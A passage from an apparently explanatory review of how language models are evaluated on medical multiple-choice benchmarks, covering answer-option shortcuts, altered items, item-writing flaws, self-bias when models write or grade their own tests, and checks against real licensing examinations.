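A question such as "What causes bixonimania?" has therefore tested different things at different times. Before the first blog post, it would have shown whether a model made up an explanation for an unfamiliar word. Once the posts and preprints were online, it could also show whether a chatbot relied on unreliable sources. Now a model may answer correctly only because its training data or search results describe the hoax, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

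Griot and colleagues have published the Glianorex textbooks and questions, and have added the test to a public software package for evaluating language models. A newer model may therefore have read the textbooks, seen the answer key or learned that the organ is fictional. Any repeat of the experiment should use a different invented organ and keep the questions offline until testing is finished.

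## Experiments that remove or alter parts of the question

When DeepSeek was given only the answer options of the Glianorex items, it kept about half of its above-chance score. Either language models write options that reveal too much about the answer, or multiple-choice options do this regardless of who writes them. Examination items written by people can help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have removed or changed almost every part of such items, and scores usually fall a long way. Some of the fall may come from the alteration itself, because the new item can be harder, have a different chance score or no longer have one right answer.

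### Answering without the stem

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,785 four-option items from Iran's national residency and pre-residency exams. With the stem removed, accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Human-written options therefore also contain clues to the answer, though fewer than the Glianorex options, on which DeepSeek scored 46.5%. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in language as well as in who wrote them.

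Some human-written sets contain far more clues to their answers. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 7,706 items about medical images from six sources. Open models averaged 62.6% on the full items, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the options. The paper also tested a program that guessed answers from the options, some simple measurements of them and the name of the source. It scored 51.7% on cases that the medical journal *JAMA* publishes as challenges for doctors, where random guessing would score 25%.

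Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, warn against treating every correct answer from the options alone as cheating. In one of their examples, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink listed. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because cans are recyclable, which is the knowledge the item was meant to test.

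To tell whether models use shortcuts or infer the missing question, Balepur and colleagues had three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models chose the correct answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a general benchmark about common misconceptions, the models chose the correct answer on 83% of items, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut.

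The 6% may be too low, because a model can also reconstruct a question from memory, and the item then doesn't count as having a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. Nananukul and Kejriwal used much the same procedure on medical items but treated a successful reconstruction as a possible sign of memorization. Neither test can show whether the model inferred the question or remembered it. Luck can also inflate the figure. A model that picks blindly among four options will choose the correct answer a quarter of the time, usually without guessing the question, and the item will then count as having a shortcut.

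The innocent explanation also fits patient vignettes less well than short factual questions. A model could infer from the four options in the thyroid item that the stem describes a patient with a possible thyroid problem. It could not infer the hormone levels, and the same options would suit a patient with Graves disease. A model that chose Hashimoto thyroiditis would be relying on what is common, or on what examiners like to ask, rather than on information about the patient.

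### Withholding the options

The opposite experiment keeps the stem and removes the options. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal described earlier, the fourteen models scored about 31 points lower on average without the options. MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models with specialized medical training, had the two largest drops. Such training may partly teach a model to handle exam questions, as the results for Meerkat 7B also suggested.

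Some items make no sense without their options, however, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a gap in medical knowledge. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried to avoid this by converting only items answerable from the stem alone into open-ended questions. Their collection of 38,431 five-option items covers Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5 122B, averaged 63.1% on the open-ended versions, as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

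Six medical experts checked a sample of the questions, answers and grades. They marked the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 cases, so about one in seven was poor or outdated even after filtering. Of 743 usable answers, the experts accepted 220, while DeepSeek, the grader, accepted 270. Bad questions can therefore make free-text scores too low, and lenient grading can make them too high. If the grading was lenient, the answer options also help models more than the fall in scores suggests.

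### Replacing the correct answer

A third experiment replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that has worked out the answer should select this new option, because the original answer is no longer listed. Suhana Bedi, who also led *QUEST-AI*, and colleagues tried this on MedQA in 2025, in a study described in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025). The team kept 68 of 100 items, and a clinician confirmed that the new answer was medically appropriate.

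All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost about 9 to 16 percentage points, GPT-4o more than 25, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 33 and Llama 3.3 70B nearly 40. The test had only 68 items, so a nine-point drop is about six questions. Newer models have similar trouble. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change to MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of *JAMA* cases and tested 17 models. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" only about half the time. Across all the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of choosing that option by 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

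This alteration can leave a medical item without a clearly correct answer, because the original key only had to be the best option. If the thyroid item loses Hashimoto thyroiditis, the blood tests still rule out the other three diagnoses, so "none" is right. But if an item asks for the best drug for a patient and the alteration removes it, the second-best drug may still be a reasonable prescription, and a doctor might well choose it over "none". Nearly a third of the items that Bedi's team started with did not meet the team's criteria. Automating the change therefore risks including many items in which "none" isn't clearly correct.

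Models also seem to favor or avoid the option "none of the answers is correct". On the Polish final medical exam, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 78.4% to 12.6% when this option became the correct answer. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so ignorance can't explain the result, and the model must have avoided that option or been unusually drawn to the distractors. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0%. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for "none", since the same model fell from 63.5% to 20.1% in English.

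Because "none" is the correct answer to every altered item, a model that always chose it would score 100%. A fairer test would mix these items with others in which "none" is a wrong option. Most item-writing guides advise against using "none" as an option at all, and the rules that Balepur and colleagues use count it as a flaw.

Guo and colleagues also tried other wordings for the replacement option. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in only 25% of the *JAMA* cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. They call the gap between finding a correct answer and declining to give a wrong one a "humility deficit". The gap matters because a real patient's disease may not be among the diagnoses being considered. But "I don't know" is an odd correct answer when a model has ruled out the other options, so the lower rates may partly reflect a sensible reading of the words.

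### Changing the number and form of the options

Lasik and colleagues also rewrote items that combine several answers. Some Polish items list numbered statements and offer options such as "1, 3 and 4". In the altered version, the model has to name every true statement itself. Other items include an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version drops it, and the model has to select both answers. Here are the results for Qwen3.5 122B on the Polish final medical exam:

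| Alteration | Original items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Select every correct option | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| Correct option replaced by "none" | 88.3% | 52.8% |

Averaged over the three alterations and all the exams, this model lost 28.4 points in English and 31.0 in Polish. The seven general-purpose models as a group lost about 38 points in English and 37 in Polish. Lasik and colleagues conclude that standard multiple-choice scores don't reliably reflect medical competence. They found little sign that contamination was responsible.

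Much of the fall in the first row comes from scoring, because an answer in the altered format counts only if the whole list is right. A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time will get all five statements in an item right about 62% of the time (0.91⁵), which is close to Qwen's 62.8%. Qwen's score is therefore compatible with knowing most of the medicine. The original format rewards partial knowledge, because a model that knows statement 2 is false may be able to rule out three of the five options and often reach the right answer despite misjudging another statement.

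Guo and colleagues varied the number of distractors. They began with the key and one distractor, then added the item's other distractors one at a time. Accuracy fell at every step, and they conclude that models increasingly struggle to separate signal from noise. But the chance score also falls, from 50% with two options to 33% with three and 25% with four. By the guessing formula given earlier, a model that knows a share k of the answers scores k + (1 − k) / n on average with n options. Going from two options to three lowers this by (1 − k) / 6, and going from three to four lowers it by (1 − k) / 12. The second drop should therefore be half the first, even if extra options don't confuse the model at all. The reported drops, in percentage points, can be checked against that:

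| Model and benchmark | Drop from the second distractor | Drop from the third | Third drop expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MedQA | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MedQA | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, *JAMA* cases | 14 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, *JAMA* cases | 10 | 7.1 | 5 |

Guessing accounts for almost all of the pattern except in the last row, where it leaves about two points unexplained. The larger model loses less on MedQA because it guesses less often, which doesn't require any special resistance to noise.

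Changing the instructions can affect a score more than any of these alterations. Lasik and colleagues ran the unaltered exams with an older prompt that contained a sample answer and with a simpler prompt that, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. On the English version of the final medical exam, Qwen3.5 9B scored 2.4% with the older prompt and 78.5% with the simpler one. A score so far below chance must be a formatting failure rather than ignorance of medicine, but a smaller formatting failure could easily be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

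### Removing one clue at a time

An experimenter can avoid many of these problems by changing only a suspected clue. Wang and colleagues found 306 image items in which the key was clearly longer or more specific than the distractors. They used GPT-5.4 to edit the options to reduce the difference without changing the stem, the image or the key. Average accuracy fell by 6.6 points. In smaller sets of edits, accuracy fell by 3.5 points for items whose distractors contained implausibly absolute words, such as "always" and "never", and by 4.8 points for items whose key stood out by naming a location or direction.

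After the length edits, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.9 points less often. If the items had just become harder overall, the errors should have spread across all the distractors. It's still possible that the extra detail made the edited options more medically plausible. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid, but that doesn't show how tempting the edited options were.

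Length is therefore a clue to the correct answer in medical questions used to test doctors. It did not seem to help DeepSeek much on the Glianorex questions, so a generated set can lack a fault that human-written sets have.

Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 items with fewer shortcuts. Models scored 5.2% on these without the image and 12.3% with only the options. If a five-option item contained no clues, models should still score 20% by guessing. The scores are probably lower because the selection favored items that models got wrong without the image. The set is useful for finding models that can read images, but its low scores don't measure how much the edits achieved.

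### Whether people would lose marks too

A correct answer after part of a question is removed is easier to interpret than a wrong answer after the question is altered. If a model answers correctly without the image or the patient description, it didn't need that information. Lasik and colleagues cite earlier work, including Gu and colleagues' *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), as showing that models sometimes answer correctly when key parts of a question are missing. A lower score on an altered item could mean that the model relied on the format, that the item became harder for everyone, or that it no longer has a correct answer.

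Expert review can address the last possibility. To separate the other two, researchers would have to give the original items to one group of students and the altered ones to another. Suppose the students' average falls from 80% to 60% and a model's falls from 85% to 55%. Twenty points of the model's drop would then reflect items that are harder for students too, and about ten would be specific to the model. Without the students' scores, all thirty points would look like a weakness of the model. The clinician who reviewed the items for Bedi's team could confirm that they had correct answers, but could not determine how many doctors would have found them.

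Alterations also differ in how closely they resemble problems in medical practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* notes that test data often differ from routine clinical data in structure and completeness. A missing diagnosis is a realistic problem, but a list of numbered statements is not. A drop in score on items with numbered statements shows that the score depends on the exam's format, which is a narrower finding than that the model is unreliable with patients.

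### Flaw rates in generated and human-written items

The experiments on examinations show that reliance on the options did not begin with generated items. Whether generated items make it worse depends on how often they have the faults that encourage it. In the broadest comparison, which did not focus on medicine, Balepur and colleagues used language models to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules from education research. The most common flaws were ambiguous stems, indirect questions, unclear language, options that don't fit the stem grammatically, and implausible distractors.

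Sets taken from student exams had fewer writing flaws than sets written by crowdworkers or generated automatically, but their items were more often available online. HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark whose wrong endings came from a model, had the most flaws, and its average item broke more than 40% of the writing rules. It dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about current generators. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, had the fewest writing flaws of the sets that didn't come from exams.

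Writing flaws usually made items harder. On average across the benchmarks, ten models scored 75% on items with at least two flaws and 84% on those with fewer. Removing the flawed items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, while removing items with shortcuts or items found online did not change any model's rank. Researchers have paid a lot of attention to clues that raise scores, but flaws that lower scores may deserve more.

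The checking is unreliable. On exam items that people had already labeled, the strongest general-purpose judges agreed with about 87% of the labels. Flaws were rare in those items, so a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed with 93%. The ranking of the benchmarks is therefore more believable than the exact rates.

MMLU and MMLU-Pro are the most useful pair. MMLU is a general benchmark built from student exams, with four options per item. MMLU-Pro is a revised version with up to ten options, and language models wrote the extra distractors:

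| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Items found online | 45% | 24% |
| Items with a shortcut | 12% | 12% |
| Items with an implausible distractor | 7% | 17% |
| Items with more than one correct answer | 10% | 22% |
| Average score of ten models | 79% | 63% |

In one MMLU-Pro item, the correct answer for the change in an element's atomic number is "zero", but a model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Items like this must account for some of the lower average score.

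The rates per item make the language models look worse than they were, because an item with nine distractors has three times as many that could also be correct as an item with three. If every distractor has the same independent chance p of also being correct, an item with d distractors has a fault with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. A rate of 10% with three distractors implies that p is about 3.5%, and a rate of 22% with nine implies about 2.7%. By this estimate, MMLU-Pro's distractors were no more likely to be accidentally correct than the exam writers', and the rate per item was higher because developers asked for many more distractors.

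For medical benchmarks, this suggests that the seven-option items in PubHealthBench are more likely to have a second defensible answer than four-option items from the same generator. Generated sets also inherit two problems from examinations. Some options help a model guess, and some items do not work without their options. Generation may add repetition, because a single generator can repeat the same pattern across thousands of items. In VietMed-MCQ, for example, option B was the correct answer to half the items.

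Generated items also tend to lack the corrections that exam questions receive through use. The Iranian exam authority lets students and doctors object to an answer key before it becomes final, and the Swiss board had already revised its banked items after earlier exams. Researchers usually publish model scores from a generated benchmark's first use, and testing models doesn't produce the objections that help exam boards find wrong keys.

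## Comparing generated and human-written questions on the same models

To see how much the flaws in generated questions change a model's score or rank, researchers can give the same models a generated test and a human-written one. Counting the flaws doesn't show this. The strongest studies that compare the two kinds of test cover mathematics, general knowledge, translation and reading, and nobody seems to have repeated them with medical questions. The closest medical study tests models that grade answers, not models that write questions. How far the results from other subjects apply to medicine therefore depends on what causes them.

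### Measuring self-bias

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark it wrote. This may mean that the model has an advantage, or only that the benchmark is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They do the same for a human-written benchmark on the same subject, and the difference is the self-bias:

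self-bias = (model's score / reference average) on its own benchmark − (model's score / reference average) on a human-written benchmark

If the reference models average 70% on the generated benchmark, and the model scores 62% on the human-written one against an average of 60%, the result is:

0.80 / 0.70 − 0.62 / 0.60 = 1.14 − 1.03 ≈ 0.11

This model is 3% better than average on the human-written test and 14% better on its own.

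Yuan and colleagues had seven models write benchmarks and answer each other's questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a reference average of 70%, these equal about seven and four percentage points. The human-written benchmark for language understanding, MMLU-Pro, itself includes distractors from language models.

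The formula uses the human-written benchmark as the correct standard, which is a problem if some models saw its items in training. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this contamination in several models. Contamination raises a model's relative score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look too small and makes uncontaminated models look more biased than they are. These errors cancel in the two averages because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any benchmark must average exactly 1. They wouldn't cancel for a developer who compared one model's results on its own medical items and on MedQA.

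### Why a model agrees with its own wrong keys

Yuan and colleagues divided self-bias into three sources and measured each separately. To measure the effect of wording, they had each model rephrase human-written questions. To measure the effect of topic choice, they used each model's own questions but had another model, o3-mini, rephrase them and supply the answer keys. For the effect of wrong keys, they had each model supply the keys to human-written questions.

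| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the sum of the three sources in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are rough, because the three sources overlap and add up to more than the total. They may also be too high, because the models were answering questions from difficult human-written benchmarks, where they probably made more mistakes than they would on questions they wrote themselves.

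A wrong key helps the model that wrote it. For example, methimazole is the usual drug for Graves disease, but in early pregnancy doctors generally prefer propylthiouracil because methimazole carries a higher risk of birth defects. A model that has learned the rule but not the exception might write an item about a woman with Graves disease who is six weeks pregnant and record methimazole as the key. When that model takes the test, it makes the same mistake and is marked correct, while a model that chooses propylthiouracil is marked wrong.

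The writer's advantage from such items is:

advantage = share of wrong keys × (writer's rate of choosing them − rival's rate of choosing them)

Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong. The model that wrote the questions chooses those wrong answers 70% of the time, and another model with equal knowledge but different gaps chooses them 25% of the time. The model that wrote the questions then gains 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.25), or 4.5 percentage points, over the other model.

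A model can have an advantage on questions it wrote even if its answers vary. Suppose one model answers methimazole 70% of the time and propylthiouracil 30% of the time, and another does the reverse. Each model will match its own answer key 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but will match the other's key only 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that models in a group match their own keys at least as often, on average, as they match keys drawn from the whole group.

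Small models repeat their mistakes on medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had Qwen3 8B answer each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Rewording the question may not help. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but these results don't show whether they repeat the remaining ones any less.

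The same thing probably happens when an item has two defensible answers, a common fault in generated items. The model that wrote the item records one of them as the key, and it is likely to choose the same one when it is tested.

### What pooling several generators fixes

Yuan and colleagues' remedy uses several generators. Each model lists possible topics and other features for the questions, then revises its list after seeing the other models' lists. The models write their questions, and a randomly chosen model rephrases each one. All the models then answer each question, and the model that wrote it reviews their answers and reasoning before setting the final answer key. Finally, the method combines the questions into one benchmark. It takes more questions from generators whose own benchmarks score the models similarly to the combined benchmark, and recalculates each generator's share until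 the shares stop changing.

These are the results in mathematics:

| Stage | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Items from one generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| After sharing topics, rephrasing and correcting keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| After also pooling the generators equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| After also weighting the generators | 0.014 | 0.94 |

The starting value differs from the earlier 0.103 because these runs used a larger, changing group of reference models. Across three subjects and two methods of generating items, the average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

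Pooling questions from several generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely because it dilutes each model's own items. In a pool from three generators, each model wrote only a third of the items, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033 even if the items are no better. Yuan and colleagues report 0.031. With seven generators, dilution alone would reduce it to 0.014, and they report 0.008.

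A self-bias near zero is therefore poor evidence that the answer keys are right. The share of keys that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so it still judged about one in nine wrong. The improved correlation is more convincing because it depends on an outside test, but a correlation of 0.833 still leaves about 30% of the variation between models unexplained by a linear fit.

### When the generators share an error

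Suppose every generator in the pool answers methimazole for Graves disease and misses the exception for early pregnancy. If one of them writes a question about a patient in early pregnancy and keys methimazole as correct, the others' answers will all match the key. The rival chooses the wrong key as often as the writer does, so the formula for the writer's advantage gives a self-bias of zero, even though a model that applies the exception is marked wrong.

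The weighting step can make this worse. If a generator's answer keys are right where most of the others' are wrong, its results will differ from the pool's, so the final benchmark will include fewer of its items.

Shared errors appear to be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same company or are both accurate. Using generators from different companies should therefore help, but using only the strongest models may not. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A benchmark developer who used that vote to set the answer key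 would have overruled the best model on many questions it got right.

Agreement among models is more useful for checking answer keys that the models didn't supply, because their answers can then contradict the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When the same models supply the key, their agreement mostly shows that they learned similar things.

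Searching for contrary evidence may expose some shared errors. Wang and colleagues, who sampled the eight MedQA answers, also retrieved documents that might support a different option and had the model answer again. Across their tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. A changed answer is therefore worth sending to a doctor, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

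### Models that write and grade their own tests

Wrong keys can't explain self-bias on tests that have no keys. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the test also graded the translations. Here are the average ranks, where lower is better:

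| Model that translated | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Each model came first on its own test, so the choice of test-writer decided the winner.

To separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it, Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own grades with scores from an independent program. The models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on their own texts than on the others'. When the models also did the grading, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Xu and colleagues measured these advantages against the two other models' tests, which have their own biases, and not against a human ranking.

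The advantage a model gets from writing the test texts seems to depend on how well it knows the language. In the less common languages, each model's texts had their own repetitive quirks, which that model was better at translating. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, the bias fell for all three models. The bias was also small when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. A similar test with chatbot prompts found little bias in English and Korean, except that GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

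When a model writes the health questions for a benchmark, the results may favor that model. This is a problem for medical benchmarks in languages with few existing tests, such as Bemba.

Models are already commonly used to grade free-text medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical information service. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Because the measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model can't appear biased just because its answers are good.

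A grading rubric hardly reduced the bias, which was 1.22 places with one and 1.26 without. The main experiment hid names, and revealing them reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so the graders were probably responding to style or content rather than the name. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Large differences between models remained despite their bias toward their own answers. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average rank of 1.89, and the two Qwen models came last at 6.52 and 6.99, even though they showed the same bias. The other five had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a range about as wide as the average bias. GPT-5.6 Sol finished just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, at 4.30 against 4.39. Excluding each model's ranking of its own answers changes those averages to about 4.67 and 4.47, which reverses the order.

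These results don't show which graders were right, because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete. They also concern only grading, since physicians wrote the questions. A medical benchmark in which one model writes the conversations and rubrics and also grades the answers could be biased in both its questions and its grading.

### Valid questions that are easier

Generated tests can also differ from human-written ones even when they favor no model and their answer keys are correct. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negative statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. Both also use edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether the reader has understood it. For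 example, a passage might say that a fire destroyed everything except a guitar and a car, and the edited version might say that only the car survived.

Getting acceptable questions took several rounds of prompting. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, and automatic filters chose one. One of the researchers judged that 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the final DROP questions were valid.

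Sixteen language researchers then compared generated and human-written material without knowing which was which. For CondaQA, they tended to prefer the generated edits, but the lead was clear only for edits that rephrased a negative statement, where they preferred the generated version in 32% of comparisons and the human-written one in 19%. For DROP, they preferred the human-written edits in 34% of comparisons and the generated ones in 19%. Gill and colleagues suggest that generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the instructions more closely.

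Models found the generated questions easier. These are the scores on the unedited questions, in percent (accuracy for CondaQA, and a measure of word overlap with the correct answer for DROP):

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
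| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On DROP, every score was 17 to 24 points higher with the generated questions, but the order of the models stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first. Easier questions therefore don't necessarily change the ranking, and the size of the drop in difficulty doesn't predict whether they will.

GPT-4 Turbo gained little from writing the questions. With the five models as the reference group, the self-bias formula gives about −0.05 on CondaQA and +0.03 on DROP. People supplied the answers to the generated questions in this study, so the small bias fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys cause most self-bias.

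The same checking may explain part of the gap in difficulty. Gill and colleagues used only generated questions that one of them had judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. The human-written questions didn't go through these checks, so some may have been hard because they were ambiguous. The checks may also have made the generated set easier, as agreement filters do.

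Generated tests aren't always easier, as the Singapore trial with family doctors also showed. *YourBench* (2025) used Wikipedia pages to generate new versions of seven MMLU subjects, including anatomy, and models scored lower on them than on the originals. Some of the added difficulty could come from faulty questions, since human reviewers judged only about 85% of the questions YourBench generated from another set of documents to be valid. The models ranked in the same order on the old and new tests when scores were averaged over the subjects, but for individual subjects the correlation between a model's two scores was only 0.38. A generated benchmark can therefore rank models well overall but be unreliable for identifying the best model in a single subject, such as anatomy.

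### Which comparisons are safe in medicine

The figures for self-bias in mathematics and language understanding don't transfer directly to medicine. Yuan and colleagues had models write questions from a description of the task and supply the answer keys from what they had learned in training. Many medical benchmarks take their keys from a guideline or textbook, which should prevent many of the errors that a model would make in the key and repeat when answering. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had no advantage on the Glianorex items it generated, whose keys came from a textbook. Having doctors review every key should reduce the problem further, but on most large benchmarks they check only a sample.

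The general figures are a reason for caution until someone measures self-bias on medical items. If the reference models average 80%, a self-bias of 0.058 equals about five points and one of 0.103 about eight. A model that leads by three points on a benchmark it wrote may therefore have no real lead. If it trails on its own benchmark, the result is easier to believe, because self-bias would have worked in its favor.

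Comparisons are safest when the gap is large and neither model wrote or graded the test. In the study by Xu and colleagues, all three strong models ranked three much weaker open models in the same order, although GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3 32B, which came last, lower than the other two strong models did. Comparisons involving models from the same developer as the generator also need some caution. In the medical grading study, models ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than graders from outside the family did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much models favor other models in their family.

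A difference of a few points or a ranking within one specialty is much weaker evidence. Scores from generated and human-written tests aren't interchangeable. Every model in Gill and colleagues' DROP comparison would have appeared to improve greatly if someone had replaced the human-written questions with generated ones between two releases.

Developers who pool questions from several generators can make the comparisons fairer with almost no extra work by also reporting each model's score on only the questions that other companies' models wrote. This removes the direct advantage a model gets from questions written by its own company's models, but not the errors that all the generators share.

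## Checking a generated benchmark against real examinations

A developer can use six steps to check whether a generated benchmark resembles a real examination. The early steps need no test-takers, but the later ones need many students, many models or both.

| Step | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| Match the official content outline | The items cover the examination's subjects in the right proportions |
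| Search for copied items | Later agreement doesn't come from comparing the examination with itself |
| Put generated and real items in one test | Differences in results come from the items, not from the test-takers or conditions |
| Compare difficulty and discrimination | The generated items are about as hard and separate strong from weak test-takers about as well |
| Fit an item response model | One underlying ability can explain the answers to both kinds of item |
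| Measure agreement across many models | The benchmark ranks models much as the examination does |

Many developers do much less checking than this. Chen and colleagues audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that 31 had no clear data audit or expert review.

### Matching the outline

Licensing bodies publish an outline, or blueprint, of the subjects an examination covers and how many items each one gets. Ito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, had OpenAI's o3 write items to such an outline. The real examination has 200 items. For ten subjects, o3 wrote the required number, from 6 on image engineering to 36 on radiation science and engineering, for a total of 192. Ito and colleagues left out the other 8 items, on healthcare safety management, because the subject was new in 2025 and they had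 no past items to show the model.

Experts gave the generated items 4.73 out of 5 for content coverage, the highest of five ratings, though only one expert saw each item. The item counts match those of the real examination because the researchers specified them. The generated set has no items with images, while 27 of the 200 real items required one. Such items are probably also the hardest for a language model to write.

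Matching the number of questions in each of ten broad subjects doesn't show that a generated benchmark covers the same topics as the real examination. All 30 items on basic medical sciences could be about the heart and the counts would still match. A stricter check would sort the generated and real items into narrower topics and by task, such as recalling a fact or choosing a treatment.

Examination outlines also differ by country. In *KorMedMCQA*, Kweon, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested models on Korean licensing examinations for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and dentists. Health professionals reviewed 200 questions that at least two of three leading models got wrong, and traced 34% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of Korean health regulations. A benchmark that perfectly matched the American outline would not detect those gaps.

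### Searching for copies

Ito and colleagues gave o3 five years of past examination items to work from. This helps a model match the style, but it also makes copying easy, and they don't report checking for copied items.

A copied item will pass every later check because it has the same difficulty and discrimination as the original. Changing only the woman's age in the thyroid item from 34 to 41, for example, would still produce a copy for this purpose.

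Comparing two benchmarks as a whole won't find copied questions. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) compared a generated benchmark with MMLU-Pro and found that they used different words but were close in meaning. The generator could have achieved this by reproducing MMLU-Pro items from its training data. The paper argues that it can't have, because its instructions never mentioned MMLU-Pro, but a model can reproduce training data even when the prompt doesn't name the source.

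A better way to detect copying is to find the closest real item for each generated one, first by shared runs of words and then by meaning, and have a person read the closest pairs. Real items from different years resemble each other, which provides a baseline. If the generated items are closer to past examinations than each year's real items are to earlier ones, the generator is probably copying. The search can cover only the items the developer has, so it can't rule out copying from a private question bank.

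### Putting both kinds of item in one test

If one class takes the generated items and another takes the real ones, a difference in scores may only mean that one class was stronger. A mixed test avoids this problem by giving both kinds of item to the same students, and it can also show where a difference comes from. In Knight and colleagues' pediatrics trial, 159 students took a mixed test, and the human-written items discriminated better on average than Copilot's. Most of the gap was among the worst items. The five best of each kind averaged 0.49 for the human items and 0.44 for Copilot's, but the five worst averaged 0.11 and −0.07. Dropping a few bad items would have brought the discrimination of Copilot's set much closer to that of the human set.

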